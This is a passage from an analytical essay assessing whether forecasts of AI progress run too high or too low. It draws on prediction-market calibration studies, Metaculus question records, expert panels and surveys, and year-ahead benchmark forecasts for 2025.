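The 94% in that headline is much less informative. It counts a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents four hours before the market closed. Someone who knew nothing about American football could price all 32 Super Bowl teams at 3 cents and score 97%. *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses* similarly criticizes McCullough's method for mixing contests among many candidates with plain yes-or-no questions. Its own analysis found the plain questions well calibrated.

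As the previous section described, Manifold's ordinary markets had a final lean of 0.9 points, so a crowd with money or reputation at stake mostly learns that things tend not to happen. There is one large exception that matters for AI.

### Traders overpay for "yes" when the question is about one company or person

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, compared the prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts over their last ten days with the results. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. It would be easy to conclude that traders pay too much for exciting events that never happen. But the cheap contracts include bets on "no" as well as bets on "yes". For "yes" contracts alone, the fitted line is

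percentage that win − price in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents

The fitted line gives a 3.4% chance of winning at 5 cents, 50% at 50 cents and 96.5% at 95 cents. The error changes sign at 51 cents, near the middle, so this is mostly the timid forecaster's pattern and not a preference for change. For entertainment contracts, the fitted line instead stays below the price at every level, so "yes" was overpriced even when it was the favourite.

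Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, sorted Kalshi's markets by subject. A single-name market concerns one company or individual, such as whether Jeff Bezos will attend the Super Bowl or whether Tesla will reach a delivery target. A broad-based market concerns something no one person controls or knows in advance, such as inflation or the price of Bitcoin. For each market with enough trading, they averaged the "yes" price over the first 80% of its trading life, then compared these averages with how often the events happened.

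| Kalshi markets | Average price of "yes" minus share that resolved "yes", in points |
|---|---|
| Single-name | 4.5 |
| Entertainment | 3.1 |
| Unclassified | 2.4 |
| Sports | 1.3 |
| Politics | 1.1 |
| Weather | 1.0 |
| Broad-based | 0.2 |

The single-name figure rests on 6,386 markets and has a standard error of 0.44 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Nor is reluctance among traders to set extreme prices, because "yes" was overpriced in every price range, including among the favourites. The gap was widest in the middle of the price range, where contracts priced in the forties resolved "yes" 37% of the time.

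The 37% comes from the paper's July revision, which gives every market the same weight so that a few heavily traded ones can't dominate the result. In May, before that revision, Edelstein (2026) reported in *Study's Finding* that single-name contracts priced near 46% had resolved "yes" only 21% of the time. The 37% is the better figure to quote. It also fits a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, cited by Bartlett and O'Hara, of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on whether somebody would mention something. In those markets, "yes" bets at 50% paid out about 40% of the time.

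In each Kalshi trade, one person posts an offer and another accepts it, and the people who accept offers are the ones who overpay. On single-name markets they bought "yes" in 60.9% of contracts, but only 32.5% of contracts, weighted by volume, resolved "yes". Edelstein points out that the losses come from the price, since a bet that wins a third of the time would be a good one at 25 cents. In one market, traders bet on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. He had gone in 2017, 2019 and 2022, and "yes" opened at about 77 cents and stayed near there until game day, when it became clear that he wasn't coming. The traders who had posted the offers made $1.18 million.

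Selling "yes" on every such market would have been profitable but risky, which may explain why traders haven't pushed the prices down. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that across 14,988 settled single-name markets, this strategy would have earned $9.91 million before fees, more than double what the people posting offers made by trading on both sides. But its results varied over three times as much from market to market, and all of its worst losses came in markets where the event happened. Some of the people buying "yes" on questions about one company know the answer, so a trader who always sells to them can lose a great deal at once. Bartlett and O'Hara also find that the overpricing on Kalshi got worse as trading volume rose through 2025.

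Chen and colleagues found similar overpricing on Manifold in 6,150 markets where users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets resolved "yes", so prices were 4.4 points too high on average, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. Markets about outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced. The 4.4-point gap is nearly the same as the one for companies and celebrities on Kalshi, even though these Manifold markets involve play money and private goals.

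Many AI questions are like this. For example, "Will OpenAI release its next model by June?" is about one company and something it wants to happen, and its employees will know the answer before anyone else. A lean of four or five points toward yes would be a reasonable first guess for such questions. It is only a guess because more than nine in ten of the single-name markets on Kalshi are about where something will place in a ranking or whether somebody will say a particular phrase, and only 41 of the 15,516 concern OpenAI's governance.

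We also have less reason to expect this lean on questions about technical progress, such as whether the best score on a benchmark will pass 80%. Many laboratories are trying and any of them can succeed, so the answer doesn't depend on a single company's schedule. To test whether forecasts on the two kinds of question differ in this way, we need forecasts about AI itself.

### The 2021 check of Metaculus's AI questions

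The first serious check of whether AI forecasts err in one direction dates from July 2021. Prieto later described its conclusion as weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias toward predicting faster progress, which is a fair summary.

The analyst went through all 259 AI questions on Metaculus at the time and found 41 resolved questions that asked whether some development would happen by a given date. For each one, the analyst took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way from the question's opening to its close. The analyst flipped three questions that had reversed wording.

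The forecasts implied 17.48 "yes" resolutions, but there were 11. The average forecast was about 43%, and about 27% of the questions resolved "yes", so the forecasts were about 16 points too high on average. If the questions were independent and the forecasts correct, the chance of 11 or fewer "yes" resolutions would be 2.48%.

Even the more cautious forecasters expected too much. Using the lower-quartile forecast on each question (a quarter of forecasters went lower) brings the expected number down to 13.65. That is still above 11, although luck could easily explain the gap.

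The crowd's Brier score was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected from perfectly calibrated forecasters, so the score alone would not have revealed any of this. Moving the forecasts further from 50% would have barely improved them, so underconfidence probably does not explain the lean.

The analyst still called the evidence weak, mainly because the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, and that caution was right. If every pair of the 41 outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, the chance of 11 or fewer would rise from 2.48% to roughly 12%. The crowds were also small. A quarter of the way through, the median number of forecasts was 12 on the questions from Metaculus's separate AI site and 39 on the rest. All the questions ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less, so we can't learn much from them about forecasts for 2030.

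Some of the questions resolved "no" for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. On some, nobody seemed to have tried the task. On another, a system met the technical requirement, but nobody submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. These forecasts still misled anyone who relied on them, but the forecasters' mistake was to expect that someone would attempt the task or submit the result, rather than to overrate the technology.

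Two features of the data may hide part of the forecasters' tendency to expect too much, too soon. Up to 40 overdue AI questions were unresolved in 2021 and still unresolved 18 months later. If most of the missing answers are "no", as they usually are, the full set would probably make the forecasters look worse. Some questions may also have closed early because the event had happened. The quarter mark would then have come sooner on those questions than on the others, which makes forecasts look too low, as the previous section showed.

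Seven of the 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date. That is mostly because questions about events that happen early resolve first, so it is weak evidence that forecasters expected AI too late. The analyst therefore checked, for all 41 questions, how likely the crowd had thought the event was to happen by the time of the analysis. The expected numbers below are calculated from the ends of each range.

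| Crowd's probability that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Expected to have happened | Had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |

The apparent lean toward "no" disappears when the unresolved questions are included. The crowd gave 11 events at least a 25% chance. Its forecasts implied that between 5.75 and 8.5 of them would happen, and 4 did. This is also thin evidence, because commenters argued that one of the three missing events in the bottom row had happened, and changing a single ruling would remove much of the shortfall.

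Progress was faster than forecast on eight of the 16 numeric questions related to the pace of AI, and slower on the other eight. Only two of the 16 true values fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have been. Forecasters were far too confident on these questions, but they did not lean towards expecting too much progress or too little.

### What Metaculus's own analysis leaves open

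In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its record on AI questions to answer a critic who had called its forecasts on yes-or-no questions close to chance. The critic had used a subset of those questions, on which the crowd's Brier score was 0.237 (lower is better). On all 64 in the analysis, it was 0.207. On the 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, the crowd's average error score was 0.096, against 0.172 for someone who spread probability evenly over the possible range. Metaculus was clearly right that its forecasts were better than uninformed guesses.

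The analysis gives neither the average forecast nor the number of questions that resolved "yes", so readers can't tell from it whether the forecasts were biased in one direction. Metaculus referred readers to the 2021 work on that question, but said that too few questions had resolved since then to tell whether its conclusions still held.

The scores offer an indirect clue, however, that the crowd may have been too timid about whether things would happen, with probabilities too close to 50%, and too confident about how much or when. Metaculus calculated a second aggregate forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%. On the yes-or-no questions it scored 0.182, a good deal better than the plain median's 0.207. On the numbers and dates it did slightly worse, 0.103 against 0.096. One of the analysts explained in the discussion that the crowd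 had been overconfident on the worst of those questions, so the extra push made the forecast worse. The weighting by past record could also explain the improvement on the yes-or-no questions, but if the crowd was too timid there, that would account for some of any lean toward yes on the 64 questions.

### Forecasters underestimated benchmarks and overestimated much else

Prieto properly tested whether forecasts of AI progress ran too high or too low, using a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto took the aggregate forecast when each question closed to new forecasts and found where the true value fell within the forecast's range of values.

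Over all 69 questions, the true values were spread about as evenly as they would be for an unbiased forecaster, but the errors differed by type of question. AI systems did better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than they expected. Forecasters may also have expected slightly too much from economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though that result could easily be luck.

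Prieto gives good reasons to doubt that these results show AI improving faster than people expect and the world reacting more slowly. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and in some cases lack the chips used for AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards. The benchmark result bears most directly on AI, and there forecasters underestimated progress.

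When forecasters did expect too much, they tended to be far off. The true value in those cases was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. For a calibrated crowd, four times as many results should fall in the second range as in the first. Prize money doesn't seem to have helped much. About 70% of the forecasts beat spreading probability evenly over the possible values, but the average score was well below Metaculus's average for numeric questions on all subjects.

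Prieto also checked an older set of 34 AI questions, which Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. He found no sign of bias on the 23 yes-or-no questions. This seems to conflict with the 2021 result, because the two sets probably overlap. Timing may explain the difference. The 2021 analyst used forecasts from a quarter of the way through, while Prieto generally used forecasts from the close, and on Manifold most of the early bias was gone by the end. Alternatively, 23 questions may be too few to show anything but a huge bias.

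For the older set, Prieto fitted the same kind of line as in the previous section and got a slope of about 2, although the estimate was so uncertain that good calibration was barely possible. The timid forecaster also had a slope of 2, so timidity alone could explain a lean toward yes on similar questions.

The two main results are easier to reconcile. The 2021 deadline questions often depended on somebody choosing to attempt a task, then finishing it and publishing it in the required form by a given day. The benchmark questions in Prieto's set depended on the best score anyone in the world would reach, and more and more people were trying. Forecasters could easily be too optimistic about any one project while being too pessimistic about the whole field. Kalshi's single-name markets also fit this explanation, though none of these studies tested it.

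### No one has fully scored the AI questions resolved since 2024

All of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. No published study seems to have scored the AI questions that Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi have resolved since 2024 to see whether forecasts expected too much progress or too little. The large market studies include AI questions but don't report them separately. Chen and colleagues count technology releases among Manifold's outside events, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* puts technology launches in an "other" group with celebrity events and internet memes. That group makes up 42.5% of Polymarket's markets, and the paper leaves it out of its comparison by subject. Bartlett and O'Hara don't give a separate result for their 41 markets on OpenAI.

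Those 41 would be too few to settle much anyway. If they were about as uncertain as the 2021 Metaculus questions, luck alone would move the measured lean by around 7 points in either direction. An analyst would need roughly 400 independent questions to reliably detect a true lean of 4.5 points, like the one for single-name markets in general, but only about 30 to detect a lean of 16 points.

An analyst could probably find 400 AI markets easily but would struggle to find 400 independent ones, because several contracts can cover the same event with different deadlines. Model releases are a natural subject for these deadline ladders. Suppose traders give a new model a 20% chance of release by the end of January, then 40%, 55%, 70%, 80% and 88% by the end of each month through June, and the company releases it in May. The average forecast is 59%, but only the last two of the six contracts resolve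 "yes", so the forecasts lean 26 points toward yes. That lean reflects only one product arriving a few months later than traders thought most likely. If the company had released it in January, the same prices would have shown a 41-point lean toward no. An analyst should either keep one deadline per model, chosen by a fixed rule, or treat the whole ladder as a single observation.

Questions about which company will have the best model have another problem. If ten companies each have a contract, the prices add up to 100%, and exactly one company wins, then the average forecast and the "yes" share are both 10%. The lean is zero however badly the traders did, as it was for the forecaster who gave every cardinal the same chance of becoming pope. A sample full of these markets would make AI forecasts look unbiased whether or not they were. A question like "Will any AI system finish in the top ten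 of this forecasting contest?" is more useful because its form doesn't guarantee a "yes".

The rules can also be too vague for forecasts to be scored. Kalshi offered contracts on what the top AI model would be in April 2026. One would resolve "yes" if a version of Claude Opus 4.6 was the top-ranked model at 10 a.m. on April 30, but its rule didn't specify whose ranking counted. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of betting with language models, dropped the market because several leaderboards could plausibly have decided it.

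Strict wording also causes trouble. In January 2026, Kalshi traders were betting on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" in its earnings interview. When its co-chief executive talked about buying "Warner Brothers", the price of "yes" jumped. Over the next 40 minutes it fell from about 90 cents to below 40, as traders realised that the rules required the exact phrase. Traders who correctly predict an advance in AI can likewise lose their bets if the company releases the model as a "preview" or gives it an unexpected name.

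Nobody has yet scored forecasts on recent AI questions, so the best estimate has to come from related evidence. For questions on whether one company will do a particular thing by a date, that evidence suggests that forecasts lean toward yes by perhaps five percentage points, though the lean could be larger given the 2021 result. For benchmark scores, the evidence suggests that forecasts underestimate progress, but most of it predates the current generation of models.

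Neither estimate should be applied to the questions that matter most to people who plan safety work. Platforms earned their reputation for calibration on short-term questions with clear resolution rules. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, it is unclear whether that calibration carries over to distant and disputed milestones such as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In January 2023, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance of such a system, or of one with a comparable effect on the world, by 2030. Under the rule in the previous section, nobody can fairly score that forecast until the deadline has passed, and even then there will be only one outcome to score it against.

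## What expert surveys and panels show

Anyone can join Metaculus or trade on a market, so the record in the previous section is weak evidence about people who study AI for a living. Survey and panel organizers choose their respondents and often ask about dates several years away. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds.

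In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The difference does not affect anything below.

### Forecasters expected slower AI and faster climate technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute published the scores that September. Four of those questions concerned tests of AI. This is how likely each group had thought the actual results were, according to the Forecasting Research Institute:

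| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three test scores, these percentages are presumably the chances of a score at least that high, since almost nobody would put 9% on one exact score. Subtracting the averages from 100% gives the position measure from the section on method. The true values fell on average at about 0.90 in the superforecasters' distributions and 0.75 in the experts'. An unbiased group would average 0.5.

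The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters (32 times the actual amount) and 0.60 million among experts (60 times).

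The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Enthusiasm for their own field would also produce this pattern on AI, so the AI results don't show that the experts knew more about the subject. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own subject were almost equally accurate.

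Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than people expected. The rule's good overall score is therefore not a reason to apply it to AI.

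### What four linked questions can prove

If the superforecasters had been unbiased and the four AI results had been independent, the average position would reach 0.90 only about one time in 1,000. An average of at least 0.75, like the experts', would occur about one time in 25.

But the results were not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised scores on all of these tests. If the four results were perfectly correlated, they would count as one, and an unbiased forecaster would see a result as extreme as the superforecasters' about one time in ten and one as extreme as the experts' about one time in four. The right odds lie between these and the odds for independent results. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two results, four questions provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

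The olympiad result is also included in the averages partly because AI won gold. Participants forecast the year this would happen, so the question would still be open if AI had not won, which is the early-resolution bias described earlier. Excluding the result raises the averages slightly, to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, and the superforecasters' average still looks much too low.

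I think the evidence is strong that superforecasters underestimated language models in 2022, and weak that the experts did. It can't establish that either group always underestimates AI, because one misjudgement about one technology could explain all four errors. But it does rule out the idea that skilled forecasters reliably expect too much from AI.

### The panel's forecasts of test scores were too low

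Separate surveys spread over many months avoid some of the tournament's weakness. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers who have answered roughly monthly surveys since June 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. These are the experts' forecasts that can now be compared with events:

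| Question | Experts' median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| Share of US work hours using generative AI, end of 2025 | about 4% | 5.7% |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May, and growing fast |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% chance | solved in 2026, no ruling yet |
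| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | about level in July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The 40.7% score reported by Epoch AI was a mild surprise. The typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, so the result fell at about the 74th percentile of that forecast. The longer-range forecasts look much worse. Todd, who is on the panel, reports a score of 94% by September 2026. The experts' median forecast was 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030, and even for 2030 they gave only a 25% chance to a score above 93%.

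Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low, which he blames on two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in score from 2% to 4% as tiny, even though a system that doubles a low score may soon double it again.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. Soon after the panel's survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. But the hard subset had only 15 problems, according to a note below the institute's post, so the experts' 14% meant about two correct answers and GPT-5.2's score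 meant five. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

For time horizons, the panel used a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

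Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. At METR's November rate of one doubling roughly every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would have grown from 3.1 hours in May to around 12 hours by early December. This estimate is rough because METR's rate comes from a newer set of tasks and applies to its usual 50% measure. But even half that, about 6 hours, would be far above the panel's medians, and in October Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours was on track.

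Because of early-resolution bias, these results may not show that forecasts generally expect too little progress. Only the forecasts for the end of 2025 have reached their dates. The two for 2026 are close enough to theirs that the bias matters little, but the FrontierMath forecasts for 2027 and 2030 belong to a group in which those that expected too much progress can't be identified yet.

### AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but the answer may still be "no"

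The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted that August and September, the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% for 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved that November, also with AI.

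A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Optimists pointed to AI's olympiad medals and to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the prize problems. Doubters replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known methods, whereas people had spent whole careers on the prize problems without success.

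Many doubters also relied on the prize's slow history of one solution in 25 years. If that rate held, the chance of another would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost the same as the experts' medians. In effect, the median expert expected AI to be involved in solutions about as often as people had found them without it.

The forecast was low partly because of the rules for resolving the question. It resolves "yes" only if there is a credible report from the Clay Institute of a solution by AI, or by people who testify to substantial help from AI. If people solved it with AI's help, most of a group of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and for the one prize it has awarded,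 the wait was more than seven years. Several panelists thought this made "yes" almost impossible by 2027 or even 2030.

A forecaster who gave AI a 40% chance of solving a problem by 2030, and a 50% chance that Clay would confirm it in time, should have answered 20%. So the median alone doesn't show how far experts underestimated AI's ability in mathematics. The 2027 question could well resolve "no" more than a year after AI solved two of the problems. Forecasters who gave it 3% would then get good Brier scores, but anyone who used their forecasts to plan for such capable systems would have been badly misled.

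### When AI would match the best forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat those forecasts by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the Forecasting Research Institute's blog summary of the survey, which called superforecasters the most bullish group. Many who gave early dates thought AI would win because of the test's design. Many questions use weather, sports and financial data, the human standard is fixed, and new AI systems try every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objections came from survey respondents and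 are reasonable.

By July, the best AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish between the two groups on ForecastBench. Other comparisons have had similar results. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

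The panel's question remains open because it requires AI to win, and so far AI has only drawn level. A median of 2028 also implies a 50% chance of an earlier date. If AI clearly passes the standard in early 2027, the superforecasters will have been off by a modest amount and the public by more.

A shorter-term forecast about the same ability was more clearly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September. The contest has only about 50 questions, and luck plays a large part in who wins. One result that forecasters thought unlikely proves little about their calibration.

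### Forecasts of adoption are harder to judge

People who think forecasters expect too much often have adoption in mind. So far, adoption does not seem to have fallen clearly below the experts' median forecast on any of the panel's questions, but the result for the one adoption question that has reached its first date is less favourable to AI than it looks.

The question was about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. Panelists saw a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Most expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that a later version of the study put the 2024 level between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Going from 4.1% to 5.7% is an increase of about 40%, while the panelists had expected a doubling. They underestimated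 how much people used AI, and may have overestimated how fast that use was growing. Neither error deserves much weight, because 5.7% is within the study's range for 2024.

The result is clearer for revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

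Most of the panel's adoption forecasts have not come due, so any large overestimates can't be seen yet. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median forecast for AI's share of US electricity use in 2027 is 4%, up from about 1%. Experts also expect drugs discovered with AI to bring in 1.6% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2027. That forecast may well be too high, since drugs typically spend about ten years in trials and approval, and one panelist noted in 2025 that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started the final phase of trials. However, the question counts any drug whose maker reports significant use of AI in discovering it, which is a fairly generous test.

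The panelists' revisions offer some indirect evidence in the meantime. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. People who already account for everything they know should be as likely to revise down as up, so the rise suggests that AI had exceeded their expectations. However, one shift over nine months could also reflect a change of mood.

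### Researchers missed some early dates and were decades late on mathematics

The longest-running record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when AI will reach various milestones. It ran the survey in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Answers can be compared over time because the questions barely changed (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

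As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, respondents usually give three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a single date. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Newspapers tend to report the date at which the combined curve crosses 50%. That date depends partly on which type of curve the analysts choose and how they combine the curves.

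Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the 2016 answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published those of 2,778 researchers from 2023. Todd reports the mathematics forecast from the 2024 survey. A few of the milestones are clear enough to judge:

| Survey | Milestone | Date for a 50% chance | Outcome |
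|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Beat the best human players on new levels of the game Angry Birds | about 2019 | Not reached by then |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | about 2022 | Not reached by then |
| 2016 | Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| 2023 | Build a website that processes payments | by 2028 | Reached by 2026 |
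| 2023 | Fine-tune a language model | by 2028 | Reached by 2026 |
| 2024 | Solve a major unsolved mathematics problem | about 2054 | Reached in 2026 |

The two 2023 milestones count as reached because AI agents now finish software tasks that take people a week. The researchers made the mathematics forecast less than two years before the event, and the date they predicted was about 28 years too late.

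These examples don't show whether researchers usually expect milestones too early or too late. A milestone with a median date of 2054 can already have arrived early, but nobody can call it late until 2055. The two missed dates aren't evidence of excessive optimism either, since a calibrated group should miss half of its median dates. A fair score would add up the probabilities that researchers gave to each milestone in a survey happening by the end of 2026, and compare the total with the number that did. The examples do suggest that the errors differ by subject. Researchers expected AI to fold laundry decades before it made major mathematical discoveries, but the mathematics came much sooner than they expected.

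A missed date may reflect a lack of interest, as with Angry Birds. Few laboratories had much reason to build a champion at the game, so the researchers were in effect also forecasting whether anyone would try. The 2021 analysis of Metaculus found the same problem with tasks that nobody seemed to have attempted.

The surveys' best-known forecast is of when machines will outperform people at every possible task. In 2022, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2060. A year later, a larger group gave it the same chance by 2047. The 13-year change followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and suggests that these systems surprised many people in the field, but it doesn't show which date is closer to the truth. The 2023 group also gave the full automation of all occupations, an apparently similar event, a 50% chance by 2116, so the wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of progress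 does.

### A biological threshold arrived five years early

In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters when a language model would match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The experts expected this around 2030, but a model reached the threshold in 2025, an error with direct consequences for safety.

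The experts had also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model reached the threshold. Anyone who accepted both the date and the risk estimates would have planned for the lower risk until about 2030. By the experts' reasoning, the higher risk already applied in 2025.

The case attracted attention because models reached the threshold early, and thresholds they have yet to reach get no such publicity. The test also measures written answers about laboratory work, and someone who gets good advice from a model can still fail to carry out the work. The 1.5% is a forecast too, and nobody has been able to check it. But if the experts were roughly right about the risk, there were five fewer years to prepare for it than they had forecast.

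## What year-ahead forecasts for 2025 and 2026 show

Nobody can fairly score most of the expert panels' forecasts yet, because they run to 2027, 2030 or later. Year-ahead forecasts are quicker to check. If all the questions in a set come due on the same December 31, waiting until then to score them also avoids early-resolution bias. But the answers are correlated, because they all come from one year.

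### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, collected forecasts for 2025 between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. The median respondent thought there was a 50% chance that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. This group was probably more likely than others to expect too much of 2025.

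| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
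| OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Its rating for model autonomy rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Its rating for persuasion rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | No ruling |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
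| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents predicted benchmark scores well, and their misses went in both directions. Scores rose by 26 points on SWE-Bench Verified, against a forecast of 33, and by 47 points on Cybench, against a forecast of 27. The forecast of 88% for SWE-Bench Verified was very high for a single model. When Epoch AI pooled results from the many models it had run on the test, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them.

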